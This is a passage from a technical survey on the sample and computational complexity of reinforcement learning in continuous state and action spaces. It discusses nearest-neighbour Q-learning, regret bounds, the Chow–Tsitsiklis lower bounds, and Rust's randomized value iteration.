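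### Targets that contain the estimate

An error that recurs in every round accumulates. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a coarse grid adds 0.1 to every target. The estimate is 0.1 too high after one round, 0.199 after two, and 0.1/(1−γ) = 10 in the limit. In regression, the same bias would make the estimate 0.1 too high.

Fitting a function to the targets can even make the value estimates diverge. For example, if two states give no reward and both lead to the second state, the true value of each is 0. Suppose the critic assigns the value w to the first state and 2w to the second, which is exactly right when w = 0. For any other w, the target at both states is 2γw, and the least-squares fit to these targets multiplies w by 1.2γ. At γ = 0.99, w grows about a thousandfold in 40 rounds, because the fit enlarges the largest error by more than the Bellman update shrinks it.

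### Nearest-neighbour Q-learning

Shah and Xie avoid divergence by fitting only with averages. As shown earlier, under their assumptions, which include a finite set of actions, Q⋆ has a Lipschitz constant of at most C = M_r + γV_max M_p.

Nearest-neighbour Q-learning starts from an h-net, a finite set of N_h centres such that every state lies within h of at least one centre. A table q holds one number for each centre and action. An averaging operator extends the table to all other states by taking a weighted mean of the entries at centres within h, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The simplest choice puts all the weight on the nearest centre.

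The robot can follow any policy that keeps exploring. Write β for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Learning then proceeds in rounds:

1. After each transition, the learner computes the target from the reward and the averaged table at the next state. It credits the target to every centre within h of the state it started from, under the action it took.
2. The round ends when every pair of a centre and an action has received at least one target.
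3. The learner then updates the whole table at once. In round k, the new entry is (1 − α_k) times the old one plus α_k times the mean of its targets, with α_k = β/(β + k).

With unlimited data, a full update would apply the joint operator G, which extends the table by averaging, applies the Bellman update and reads off the result at the centres. G is still a contraction. If two tables differ by at most D in any entry, their weighted means differ by at most D at any state, and so do the maxima over actions and the expected values over next states. The Bellman update multiplies this difference by γ, so the updated tables differ by at most γD, and repeated updates converge to a single fixed point. The first step of this argument fails for the least-squares fit in the two-state example, because the fit can change by more than its targets do.

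The fixed point differs from Q⋆ because of the grid. Averaging Q⋆ over centres within h changes it by at most Ch. If E is the largest error of the fixed point, then E ≤ γE + Ch, so E ≤ Ch/(1−γ). The samples add a second error of the same size, because they start up to h away from the centre that gets the credit. The choice

h = ε(1−γ)/(4C)

keeps the two errors together at ε/2 and leaves the other half of ε for noise.

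On the pendulum's scale of 0 to 100, with C = 100 and ε = 10, exact samples of V required 5 cells along each axis, while this formula gives h = 1/4,000, or 2,000 cells. The factor of 400 is 4/(1−γ), and most of it accounts for errors accumulating from round to round. A grid over two state variables needs 4 million cells instead of 25, and a grid over six needs 6 × 10^19 instead of 15,625.

### The covering time

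A round lasts until the robot has taken every action in the ball around each centre. Shah and Xie define the covering time L_h as a bound on the expected length of a round from any starting state.

In the best case, the state after each step is uniformly random. Covering all N cell–action pairs is then like collecting a full set of N coupons, which takes about N ln N draws. For a pendulum-sized problem with 4 million cells and three torques, that is about 200 million steps, or 117 days at twenty steps per second. Shah and Xie prove a similar bound for less uniform systems. They assume that, under any policy, the distribution of states m steps after any starting state contains at least a fixed fraction φ of some reference distribution. If that reference distribution is uniform, the covering time is proportional to m/φ times the number of centre–action pairs, up to a logarithmic factor.

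A pendulum with a weak motor does not satisfy such a condition, because a policy that applies no torque leaves it hanging near the bottom. Shah and Xie also treat systems in which some sequence of m actions, chosen to suit the starting state, spreads the state out. A robot that picks actions at random finds that sequence only by chance, so their bound on the covering time includes the number of actions raised to the power m + 1 as a factor. With three possible torques and a 40-step swing-up, that factor is 3^41, about 4 × 10^19. The true covering time may be much shorter, since many different torque sequences can swing the pendulum up.

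Covering times can grow exponentially with the number of states even when there are no actions to choose between. In an example from the same paper, a system steps along a line of N states and returns to the start with probability ½ at every step. Reaching the far end takes about 2^N steps on average, or about a billion for N = 30. High dimension doesn't cause this growth, since the state is a single number.

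For methods that learn from independently drawn states, the counterpart to the covering time is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often some sequence of policies can visit a region than the sampling distribution does. Belomestny and colleagues use it to bound the policy's loss in fitted value iteration. Suppose the samples are uniform on the d-dimensional unit cube and the next state has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. The next state's density can then reach about 40^d, so this argument shows only that the coefficient is at most about 4 × 10^9 in six dimensions. If the fit minimizes squared error, the bound on the loss multiplies the approximation error by the square root of the coefficient, which is at most about 63,000 here.

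### From d + 3 to d + 2

Shah and Xie prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, nearest-neighbour Q-learning reaches a worst-case error of ε with high probability after on the order of

L_h / (ε³ (1−γ)^7)

steps, up to logarithms. In the favourable case, L_h is proportional to the number of balls, which grows as ε^(−d), so the total grows as ε^(−(d+3)).

Their lower bound comes from a system in which learning a value function is the same as regression. The next state is uniformly random whatever the robot does, and the reward at x is 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise, where f is an unknown Lipschitz function. Every state has the same prospects after the first step, so

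V⋆(x) = f(x) + a constant.

An estimate of V⋆ with error ε gives an estimate of f with error at most 2ε, because f(x) equals V⋆(x) minus γ times the average of V⋆. (The published proof shifts the reward by a constant to make V⋆ equal f, but then the mean of the observed rewards no longer matches. Leaving the reward as f avoids this.) The transitions are independent, uniformly distributed regression samples, so any learner needs at least on the order of ε^(−(d+2)) transitions.

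This system has none of the difficulties specific to value learning. The robot reaches every region without deliberate exploration, and future rewards add the same constant to every Q-value. The lower bound therefore includes no penalty for a long horizon or poor exploration.

*Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) matches the lower bound's exponent with a method that keeps all the data. In the offline version, every recorded transition has its own value estimate. To update it, the learner averages, for each action, the current estimates of the k transitions with that action nearest to the next state. It then multiplies the largest of these averages by γ and adds the recorded reward. Repeating this converges for the same reason as before, since an average cannot enlarge the largest difference.

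The analysis separates the noise from the estimate. It writes each target as Q⋆ at the recorded state, plus the noise the target would have if the learner already knew Q⋆, plus γ times the learner's own error at the next state. If ε is the largest error, then

ε ≤ γε + (noise averaged over k transitions) + C × (distance to the k-th neighbour).

The noise term shrinks as 1/√k and the distance grows as (k/T)^(1/d), where T is the number of transitions. They balance when k is proportional to T^(2/(d+2)), which gives an error of order T^(−1/(d+2))/(1−γ), up to logarithms. On the order of ε^(−(d+2)) transitions are therefore enough to reach an error of ε. Zhao and Lai assume that the recording policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability and that its m-step transition density is bounded below by a positive constant.

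They attribute the extra power of 1/ε in the older bound to the samples that nearest-neighbour Q-learning discards after each round. But the table retains the influence of old targets, and the extra power seems to come from the proof. Shah and Xie first wait about 1/ε² rounds for the noise to settle. Only then do they start counting down the remaining error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k and so needs longer by a further factor of V_max/ε. If D_k is that remaining error and u_k the noise after k rounds, their own recursion is equivalent to

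(β + k) D_{k+1} ≤ (β + k − 1) D_k + β(γu_k + Ch).

The noise u_k is of order βV_max/√k. Adding up the inequalities from the first round onward shows that D_k is of order β²V_max/√k plus the grid error, so about 1/ε² rounds are enough. With this many rounds, the older algorithm also needs only ε^(−(d+2)) samples in the favourable case, up to logarithms.

Neither proof fully accounts for the effects of learning from a trajectory. The number of visits to a ball in a round depends on where the earlier transitions led, so the mean of the targets from those visits can be biased. Using only the first visit in each round removes this bias and leaves the bound unchanged. Zhao and Lai count the possible sets of neighbours as if the states were fixed before the noise, but the next state is itself part of the noise. Their argument as written uses a step from regression that needs independent samples,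 though a repair looks feasible.

Zhao and Lai's method needs no grid, so it also works on unbounded state spaces. There the worst-case error cannot go to zero, but the error averaged over the states the robot visits in the long run shrinks at the same rate, provided the robot rarely strays far. For a fixed number of samples, the computation grows only linearly with d, but the number of samples required still grows exponentially.

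### Continuous actions

The bounds above apply to a finite set of actions, and d counts only state coordinates. If the robot can apply any torque within a range, Q has d_S state coordinates and d_A action coordinates, and the covering argument treats them alike. Cells of side ε/C cut the joint domain into (C/ε)^(d_S+d_A) pieces, and each piece needs on the order of σ²/ε² samples to average out the noise. The product grows as

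ε^(−(d_S + d_A + 2)).

Nearest-neighbour Q-learning gives the same count if a grid of about h^(−d_A) actions replaces the finite action set. When Q⋆ is also Lipschitz in the action, the best action on the grid is worse than the best action overall by at most about Ch, and the analysis already includes an error of this kind. The lower bound also extends to this case, using a reward f(x,a) that depends on both arguments. Estimating only V⋆ does not lower the exponent, because a narrow bump at an untried action raises V⋆ too.

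For an arm with seven joints, d_S is 14 and d_A is 7, so the exponent rises from 16 to 23. At ε = 0.1 with L = σ = 1, this requires ten million times as many samples. Restricting each motor to three settings leaves 3^7 = 2,187 possible actions. This factor is still exponential in the number of motors, but it does not grow as ε shrinks. However, the critic then does not estimate values for torques between those settings.

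### Learning while acting

A robot that earns reward while it learns doesn't need to learn much about actions that are clearly bad. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with an optimal policy. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

The simplest case has one state and one decision per episode. This is the Lipschitz bandit, where the learner picks a point a in a d-dimensional cube and receives a noisy reward with mean f(a). Suppose it considers only the points of a grid with spacing h. The best grid point falls short of the best action by an amount of order h, which costs Kh over K episodes. Learning which of the h^(−d) grid points is best costs on the order of √(K h^(−d)). The two costs are equal at h = K^(−1/(d+2)), and the regret is of order

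K^((d+1)/(d+2)).

No method has a smaller exponent, because it takes about ε^(−(d+2)) tries to find a hidden bump of height ε, and until it finds the bump, the learner loses about ε in most episodes. Over K episodes, the average loss per episode falls as K^(−1/(d+2)), the same rate as the error in regression.

Regret has the same exponent in episodic problems, with H steps per episode, once d counts state and action coordinates together. Long and colleagues list two versions of Q-learning with regret of order H^(5/2) K^((d+1)/(d+2)), one using a fixed net and the other an adaptive partition. They also cite a lower bound with the same exponent from Slivkins (2014).

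These methods explore optimistically by adding a bonus to the estimated value of any region with few visits, so the robot goes there until it has enough data to rule the region out. In an experiment by Long and colleagues, a point moves around a square in noisy steps towards a goal with a reward of 100, and two puddles on the way each carry a penalty of 10. A learner without a bonus collected almost no reward, because the penalties it received in the puddles kept it from ever finding the goal.

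### Adaptive grids and the zooming dimension

A uniform grid divides the regions around bad actions as finely as those around good ones. Adaptive discretization starts with one large cell and splits a cell only after enough visits that the noise in its average Q estimate is smaller than the variation of Q within the cell. This takes about 1/r² visits for a cell of width r. Since an optimistic learner soon stops visiting bad regions, the cells there stay large.

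The saving depends on how many actions are nearly optimal. The zooming dimension d_z is the smallest number for which about r^(−d_z) balls of radius r cover the actions whose reward is within order r of the best, for every small r. In Lipschitz bandits, d_z replaces d in the regret exponent. Three reward functions show the range:

- If f falls off linearly from a single peak, the nearly optimal actions fit into a fixed number of balls. Then d_z = 0, and regret grows as √K up to logarithms, in any dimension.
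- If the peak is rounded like a parabola, the nearly optimal actions fill a ball of radius √r, and d_z = d/2. With six motors the exponent falls from 7/8 to 4/5.
- If f is flat apart from one small bump, nearly everything is nearly optimal at the scales that matter, and adaptation saves nothing.

In control problems, the state space limits the reduction in dimension. The nearly optimal pairs include at least one action for every state, so covering them takes at least on the order of r^(−d_S) balls. For a system with 17 state variables and 6 motors, sharp peaks would reduce the dimension from 23 to 17, and rounded peaks would reduce it to 20. A larger reduction is possible if good policies visit only a small part of the state space, in which case the relevant dimension is that of the part they visit.

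### Smooth kernels and continuous time

Long and colleagues study a learner that estimates the whole distribution of next states. It predicts an action's outcome by averaging past outcomes, with weights that fall off smoothly with distance, and sets its exploration bonus from the variance of the predicted values. This improves the dependence on the number of steps to H^(1+1/(d+2)), where d = d_S + d_A. The exponent of K is (d + d_S)/(d + d_S + 1), which is larger than Q-learning's unless the state has only one coordinate.

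The state dimension enters twice because of one term in the proof. With a kernel of width s, the regret bound is

√(H³K s^(−d)) + H² s^(−(d+d_S)) + HKs.

The first and last terms alone would give the optimal exponent. The middle term arises because the learned model and the values computed from it use the same data, so the proof has to cover every value function that might result. The table compares this bound with those for the other methods that Long and colleagues list. AdaMB (2020) learns a model on an adaptive partition, and Kernel-UCBVI (2021) is an earlier kernel method. The last column shows the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to halve the bound on the average loss.

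| Method | d_S = 2, d_A = 1 | d_S = 17, d_A = 6 | Episodes to halve the loss, d_S = 17, d_A = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, matched by Q-learning | K^(4/5) | K^(24/25) | 3 × 10^7 |
| AdaMB | K^(6/7) | K^(39/40) | 10^12 |
| Smooth kernels (2026) | K^(5/6) | K^(40/41) | 2 × 10^12 |
| Kernel-UCBVI | K^(6/7) | K^(46/47) | 10^14 |

The new theorem requires a known reward function and dynamics that bring nearby states closer together. The puddle experiment does not meet these conditions, because a move of fixed length preserves the distance between two states and the reward jumps at the edge of the goal. The new method still learned fastest of the six that Long and colleagues compared there, so its advantage in that test does not depend on those conditions. The test has only two state variables and four actions, so it gives no evidence about high dimensions.

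A second result from 2026 has a much smaller exponent because its only Lipschitz assumption concerns time, which has one dimension. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs*, Guo, Iverson and colleagues (2026) consider problems with finitely many states and actions, where decisions arrive at random moments and rewards and transition probabilities drift during an episode. They prove a regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes for both a model-based method and a form of Q-learning, with a lower bound that matches up to logarithms. The exponent 2/3 is the value of (d+1)/(d+2) at d = 1. The learner pools data from time bins whose width shrinks as K^(−1/3), and the lower-bound proof uses rewards with hidden triangular bumps along the time axis.

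This Q-learning bound still grows with the number of states S, as S^(1/3). If the states were the cells of a grid over d Lipschitz coordinates, time would count as one more coordinate, and balancing grid error against noise would give an exponent of (d+2)/(d+3).

### Discounting and dimension

Exponential growth in d is separate from dependence on the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). For a fixed d, the discounted bounds above are polynomial in the horizon, apart from any horizon dependence in the covering time.

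The power of 1/(1−γ) can be high, however, and it increases with d. The published bounds contain the factor (1−γ)^(−(d+7)) for nearest-neighbour Q-learning and (1−γ)^(−(d+2)) for the offline method of Zhao and Lai. The factor is (1−γ)^(−(d+3)) for their online method, which uses only the latest 0.9% of its data at any time when γ = 0.99 and d = 6. All three bounds treat the Lipschitz constant C as fixed, but the formula for C contains V_max, which is proportional to 1/(1−γ). Substituting this formula raises the power for nearest-neighbour Q-learning to 2d + 7. In the offline bound, the noise also grows with V_max, so the power becomes 2d + 4. Doubling the effective horizon from 100 steps to 200 then multiplies the offline bound by 256 for two state variables and by about 65,000 for six.

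For a finite set of N states, Zhao and Lai report that the best possible dependence is N/(ε²(1−γ)³), in which the exponent of 1−γ does not depend on d. In a continuous space, a longer horizon requires a finer grid, and the dependence on d comes from the number of cells. They leave open whether the exponent in their bound is necessary.

Some dependence on the horizon is exponential. As shown earlier, dynamics that stretch distances can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with the number of steps. A poor choice of step size can also make the number of updates needed grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system with one state. Suppose that state gives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 100 at γ = 0.99, and the estimate starts at 0. If the k-th update has weight 1/k, the error shrinks only as k^(−0.01). After a million updates it is still about 87, and halving it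 takes 2^100 times as many updates. With the weights β/(β + k) that Shah and Xie use, the error after a million updates is 0.01.

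## Computing value functions when the dynamics are known

Knowing a robot's equations of motion removes the need to learn them from transitions, but it does not in general remove the curse of dimensionality. In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved that even when a method can look up the reward and the exact transition density at any point, without noise, the number of look-ups it needs still grows exponentially with the number of state and action coordinates. Methods that make random choices can do better, but only under conditions that few machines meet or with computation that grows exponentially with the horizon.

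### The number of exact queries

Suppose that the state has n coordinates and the action has m, all between 0 and 1. A query (y,x,a) returns the reward r(x,a) and the density p(y|x,a) of the next state y. Both functions are Lipschitz in all their arguments with a constant K, and the reward never exceeds K in size. The method may base each query on earlier answers, and it must return an estimate within ε of V⋆ at every state. (Chow and Tsitsiklis minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which only reverses the signs.)

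The number of queries depends on how quickly the system forgets its past. The mixing condition is the one-step version of the condition that Shah and Xie use to bound covering times. It requires that, for some constant ρ > 0,

∫ [min over x and a of p(y|x,a)] dy ≥ ρ.

The system then behaves as if it restarted from a fixed distribution with probability ρ at each step. With ρ = ½, the chance of no restart in ten steps is below 1 in 1,000. The pendulum does not meet this condition either.

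For small ε and γ close to 1, the number of queries is of order

(1/((1−γ)ε))^(2n+m) with mixing, and (1/((1−γ)²ε))^(2n+m) without it.

With two state coordinates, one action coordinate, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 100^5 = 10^10 and 1,000^5 = 10^15, up to constants. At a billion queries per second, 10^10 queries take ten seconds and 10^15 take about twelve days. Three linked pendulums with a motor at each joint have n = 6 and m = 3, which raises the exponent from 5 to 15 and the query counts to 10^30 and 10^45.

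The exponent 2n + m is the number of coordinates in a query, since y and x have n each and a has m. The powers of 1−γ come from how errors accumulate. Suppose a method's estimate of the density is accurate only to within δ. With mixing, V⋆ varies by a bounded amount over the state space, so this uncertainty changes the expected next value by about δ, and the changes add up to δ/(1−γ) over the effective horizon. Without mixing, V⋆ can vary by as much as 1/(1−γ), so the total becomes δ/(1−γ)². The grid spacing must be small enough to keep this total below ε.

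Grid methods match both query counts up to constants, and they need not do much more arithmetic than that. In *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988) start value iteration on a coarse grid and repeatedly halve the spacing, running a fixed number of rounds on each grid. With one state variable and a finite set of actions, each grid takes four times as much computation as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add only a third to the computation for the finest. With mixing, the total computation is within a constant factor of the lower bound.

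### The adversary argument

The proof of the lower bound imagines an adversary who waits until the method has made its queries and then changes the system wherever the method did not look. At first the system is completely flat. The density is 1 everywhere, so every action leads to a uniformly random next state. The reward is the first coordinate of the state, x₁, which makes the value function

V⋆(x) = x₁ + γ/(2(1−γ)).

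A grid of side δ divides the space of triples (y,x,a) into δ^(−(2n+m)) cubes. Each pair of a state cube and an action cube has a column of δ^(−n) of these cubes, one for each region where the next state might land. If the method's queries fall in at most a quarter of all the cubes, then at most half of the columns can have queries in half or more of their cubes. So for at least half of the state cubes, there is some action for which at least half of the cubes in the column contain no queries.

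The adversary changes the density only in the empty cubes of those columns. In each column, it picks two groups of these cubes, each making up an eighth of the column, so that the first coordinate of every next state in the high group is at least 1/8 greater than that of any in the low group. It adds a pyramid of height δ/2 to the density in each cube of the high group and subtracts the same pyramid in each cube of the low group. The new density integrates to 1 because the pyramids cancel. It is still Lipschitz because their slopes are at most 1, and it satisfies the mixing condition because it never falls below 1 − δ/2. Every query the method made still returns the same answer.

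The pyramids move a probability of order δ towards next states with higher rewards, so a controller that knows which actions to use gains order δ whenever the state is near the centre of an altered state cube. The next state is still almost uniformly random, so this happens on at least a fixed fraction of steps, and the gains add up to order δ/(1−γ). If the total exceeds 2ε, no single estimate can be within ε of both value functions. To rule this out, the method must make δ as small as a constant times (1−γ)ε, which takes on the order of (1/((1−γ)ε))^(2n+m) queries.

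In regression, one bump hidden in one empty cube was enough to make a method fail. Here, a single pyramid in the density would change the expected next reward by only about δ^(n+1), so the adversary must place pyramids in a fixed fraction of all the cubes, and they must all change the expected reward in the same direction.

For systems that do not mix, Chow and Tsitsiklis start from a system whose state cannot leave either of two opposite corners of the state space. The reward is always 0 in one corner and always 1 in the other. The adversary's pyramids let the state move from the first corner to the second with a probability of order δ at each step. Such a move adds up to 1/(1−γ) to the value, so when δ is small the total gain is of order δ/(1−γ)². The larger bound also holds for mixing systems that may stop at random, as when a robot's fall ends the run, because a small hidden chance of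 stopping lowers the expected value of all later rewards.

The constants in the proof are very small. With K = 1, n = 2 and γ = 0.9, the argument for mixing systems gives no useful lower bound on the number of queries unless ε is below about 0.000008. The figures of 10^10 and 10^15 therefore show how fast the requirement grows, but a method might need far fewer queries at ε = 0.1.

### Average error, single states and policies

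The bounds hold for average error as well as worst-case error. In the altered system V⋆ is higher at every state (or, in the example with traps, throughout the bad corner), so the two value functions are far apart on average too. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), a survey of computational complexity in control, adds that the proof applies even to a method that finds the value of only one given state. Computing only the value of a robot's present state therefore doesn't lower the exponent for a method that makes no random choices.

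It is less clear whether the bounds also apply to finding a good policy. The 1989 paper argued that they do, because a policy that is within ε of optimal determines V⋆ to within ε. *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 2007) withdrew this argument as insufficient, but called the claim "most likely to be true". One difficulty is that knowing a policy is not enough to know its value. With only one action, there is only one policy, so finding it takes no queries, but computing its value still takes on the order of ε^(−2n) queries because the lower bound holds with m = 0. The claim is more plausible with a continuum of actions, since the adversary can hide the gain in actions that the method's policy does not use.

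### Exact densities and random draws

The table compares the exponents of 1/ε for methods that estimate the whole value function, with γ and the Lipschitz constants fixed. The exponent is 2n + m for density queries and n + m + 2 for sampled transitions. Sampled transitions therefore have the smaller exponent whenever the state has more than two coordinates, even though an exact density seems more informative than a random draw from it.

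| What the method receives | Finite set of actions | Continuous actions | 17 state variables and 6 motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values of Q⋆ | n | n + m | 23 |
| Random transitions | n + 2 | n + m + 2 | 25 |
| Exact densities, no random choices | 2n | 2n + m | 40 |

Whether a method evaluates transition densities or samples transitions, it must handle about ε^(−(n+m)) cells of states and actions. In each cell it needs the expected value of the next state, which is an integral over n coordinates. Evaluating the density at chosen points takes about ε^(−n) points per cell, because small errors between the points may all have the same sign. Averaging N random next states gives an error proportional to 1/√N in any dimension, so ε^(−2) draws per cell are enough.

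A method with access to exact densities can draw its own random samples. A density on the unit cube averages 1, so with Lipschitz constant K it never exceeds 1 + K. The method picks a uniformly random y, queries its density and accepts y with probability p(y|x,a)/(1+K). The accepted points follow the true next-state distribution, and each takes 1 + K queries on average. For a fixed K, this reduces the exponent from 2n + m to n + m + 2. The adversary cannot prevent this reduction because it must know which points a method will query before placing the pyramids.

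For a pendulum with no random pushes, one evaluation of the equations of motion gives the next state, so there is no integral to compute. The bounds of Chow and Tsitsiklis do not cover this case because the next state has no density. But the reward can still have a bump that queries miss, so even in a system whose state never changes, finding V⋆ everywhere takes on the order of ε^(−(n+m)) exact reward queries.

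### A random grid

In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1997) asked whether random choices could remove n, the number of state variables, from the exponent altogether. He was interested in problems with many state variables but a finite set of actions, such as whether to replace a machine or when to retire. Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski (2002) note in *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points* that without random choices, the computation needed to solve such problems to within an error of ε is still at least of order ε^(−2n).

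Rust's method replaces the grid with N states s₁, …, s_N, drawn uniformly at random and then kept fixed. One round of value iteration computes

V_new(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ w_k(s,a) V(s_k) },

where the weight w_k(s,a) is proportional to the density p(s_k|s,a) and the N weights for each action add up to 1. The rounds converge for the same reason as in nearest-neighbour Q-learning. The method stores only the N values at the sampled states. To find the value of any other state, it applies the same formula there, with no interpolation.

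For a single state, the error of the random sum shrinks as 1/√N, as in any Monte Carlo estimate. The estimate has to be good at every state at once, but since the density is Lipschitz in s, the errors at nearby states are similar. The largest error over the cube behaves like the largest of exponentially many random errors. As with the cell averages in regression, this adds only a logarithmic factor, which here is a power of n. Rust proves that the expected worst-case error is at most ε if N is of order

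n² |A|² K_r² K_p² / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²),

where |A| is the number of actions and K_r and K_p bound the size and steepness of the reward and the density. Each round takes on the order of |A|N² operations, so the total work grows as n⁴/ε⁴. If the other constants stay fixed, doubling the number of state variables multiplies this bound by 16.

This does not contradict the lower bound of ε^(−(n+2)) for sampled transitions. A learner that has only sampled transitions must store an estimate for every state in advance, and its samples can miss a bump in the reward. Rust's method looks up the reward and the densities at s when someone asks for the value of s, so it cannot miss a bump there. Rust contrasts this with a method of Keane and Wolpin (1994), which also uses random integration but then fits a function to the computed values. Fitting reintroduces the curse of dimensionality because it requires approximating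 a general Lipschitz function.

Randomization cannot remove the action dimension m from the exponent when actions are continuous. With one state and no future rewards, solving the problem means finding the maximum of an unknown function of m variables, and random choices speed up the search for a hidden bump in that function by at most a constant factor.

### When a random grid is enough

Rust's bound is polynomial in n only if K_r and K_p are. Blondel and Tsitsiklis show that K_p can easily grow exponentially. If the n coordinates of the next state are independent and each has density 2y, their joint density is 2^n y₁y₂…y_n, whose slope reaches 2^n at a corner of the cube. With 20 coordinates, this slope is about a million, and the bound on the total work contains the fourth power of K_p.

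The distribution of a physical machine's next state is usually much more concentrated. Suppose that six coordinates each receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. About three quarters of the time, the next state falls in a cube with sides of 0.04, which occupies four billionths of the state space. A million random states will almost certainly all fall outside it. Because the weights must add up to 1, the method then puts nearly all the weight on the most likely of the sampled states, even if the system would almost never reach that state in one step.

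Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, proved how restrictive this is. Consider a sequence of problems with a growing number n of state variables, and suppose that the number of random states needed grows at most polynomially in n. Then the sequence can be approximated, to any fixed accuracy, by problems in which all but about log n of the variables are close to independent uniform noise. Replacing any one of these variables with uniform noise that is independent of the previous state and action changes the value function by less than a fixed tolerance on average.

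The proof first caps the density at about N². This hardly changes the method's answer, because a density integrates to 1, so the region where it exceeds N² has a volume below 1/N², and N random states will probably all miss that region. If N is a power of n, the logarithm of the capped density is then at most a constant times log n. The average of this logarithm equals the sum, over the n coordinates, of each coordinate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform noise, given the coordinates before it. Since this sum is at most of order log n, only about log n coordinates can differ from noise by more than a fixed amount.

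For example, if the previous state determines a coordinate up to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, that coordinate has a divergence of about 3.2. If the density is at most n², the total divergence is at most 2 ln n, which allows at most two such coordinates out of 100, or four out of 1,000. In a robot, nearly every joint angle and velocity is at least this predictable a twentieth of a second ahead.

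Drawing the states from a different distribution does not remove the limit. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) shows that almost all the variables must then resemble draws from that distribution, which again does not depend on the previous state.

However, Bray's definition replaces only one variable at a time, so the theorem still allows memory that is spread over many variables. Suppose the next state is uniformly random except that, 99% of the time, the average of its coordinates stays on the same side of one half. The transition density never exceeds 2, so a modest number of random states gives a small average error in any dimension. Replacing one coordinate with noise changes almost nothing when n is large, but V⋆ depends strongly on the present state if the reward is 1 when the average is above one half and 0 otherwise. Rust's method can therefore solve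 some problems with real memory, but the memory has to be coarse, and a robot's next state depends on its present state in much finer detail.

### Planning from one state

A controller that acts in real time needs a good action only for its current state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds such an action using a number of simulator calls that does not depend on the state dimension. They assume a finite set of actions and bounded rewards, but no Lipschitz condition.

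The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures. It simulates each action C times from the present state, then does the same from each resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up the tree. For each action at a state, it averages the estimated values of the C next states, discounts the average and adds the reward. The largest result becomes the state's estimated value. At the present state, the algorithm takes the action with the largest result.

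The algorithm needs only the expected value of the next state, which it estimates by averaging over C draws. The error of this average depends on C and on the range of values, not on the number of states, so the estimate can be accurate even when the draws give little information about a distribution over millions of states. If each average adds an error of at most λ, and the estimates one level down are off by at most α, the current level's estimates are off by at most γ(λ + α). Because of discounting, the total error stays below λ/(1−γ) plus a term for the rewards beyond depth H.

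The size of the tree does not depend on the state dimension, but it is on the order of (kC)^H nodes, and H grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon. With three actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give H = 79 and C = 56 billion, which means about 10^887 simulator calls for a single decision. Even with deterministic dynamics, where C = 1 is enough, the tree for the pendulum's 40-step swing-up has about 10^19 branches.

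The formulas are pessimistic, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the running time. One is to sample less at deeper levels, where discounting reduces the effect of errors, which cuts the running time to its square root. But no method that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth with the horizon. Their proof uses a binary tree of states with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. To find the reward, a planner has to try on the order of 2^H paths, where H = ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is 229 and 2^H is about 10^69. For a fixed γ, this lower bound is a power of 1/ε, while the running time of their algorithm grows faster than any power of 1/ε. They left open which is closer to the best achievable running time.

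The tree can be shorter if a critic supplies the values at the bottom. If the critic's worst-case error is e, it adds at most γ^H e to the error at the top of a tree of depth H. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of planning reduce the critic's worst-case error by about 65%, but at γ = 0.99 they reduce it by only about 10%.

### Reading the formula

The methods so far only evaluate the model at chosen points, but an engineer also has the model's formula, which may contain information that no practical number of evaluations would reveal. For example, if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, V⋆ is quadratic too, and algebra gives its coefficients.

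A complete description does not always help, however. Blondel and Tsitsiklis cite a result about routing customers through a network of n queues to minimize the long-run average cost. The planner is given a full description of the network, which takes only about n² numbers. But the network has at least 2^n states, since each queue can be empty or not, and every algorithm that solves the problem exactly takes exponential time on some networks.

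Other problems with as many states are easy. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces N slot machines, each with n internal states, and only the machine in use changes state. There are n^N joint states, but Gittins's method finds the best machine to play next in polynomial time. If the idle machines also change state, the problem becomes at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem that hard.

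## Assumptions that lower the exponent

Gittins's method is fast because idle machines don't change state, a fact that a Lipschitz constant doesn't capture. Learners can use such information too. Each assumption removes functions from the Lipschitz class, and the number of samples needed depends on how many functions remain.

### From metric entropy to an exponent

The lower bound for regression came from dividing the metric entropy of the Lipschitz class by the information in one noisy sample, roughly ε²/σ² bits. The same division gives a rough estimate of the number of samples needed for any smaller class. If the entropy grows as ε^(−k), that number grows as ε^(−(k+2)).

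The table applies this rule to a Q-function with d_S state coordinates and d_A action coordinates, d in total. It omits constants, some of which are exponentially large.

| Assumption about Q | Entropy grows as | Samples grow as | Exponent for 17 state variables and 6 motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz only | ε^(−d) | ε^(−(d+2)) | 25 |
| Smoothness s = 2 | ε^(−d/2) | ε^(−(d/2+2)) | 13.5 |
| Low rank | ε^(−max(d_S, d_A)) | ε^(−(max(d_S, d_A)+2)) | 19 |
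| Inputs on a set of dimension 4 | ε^(−4) | ε^(−6) | 6 |
| Sum of functions of two coordinates each | ε^(−2) | ε^(−4) | 4 |
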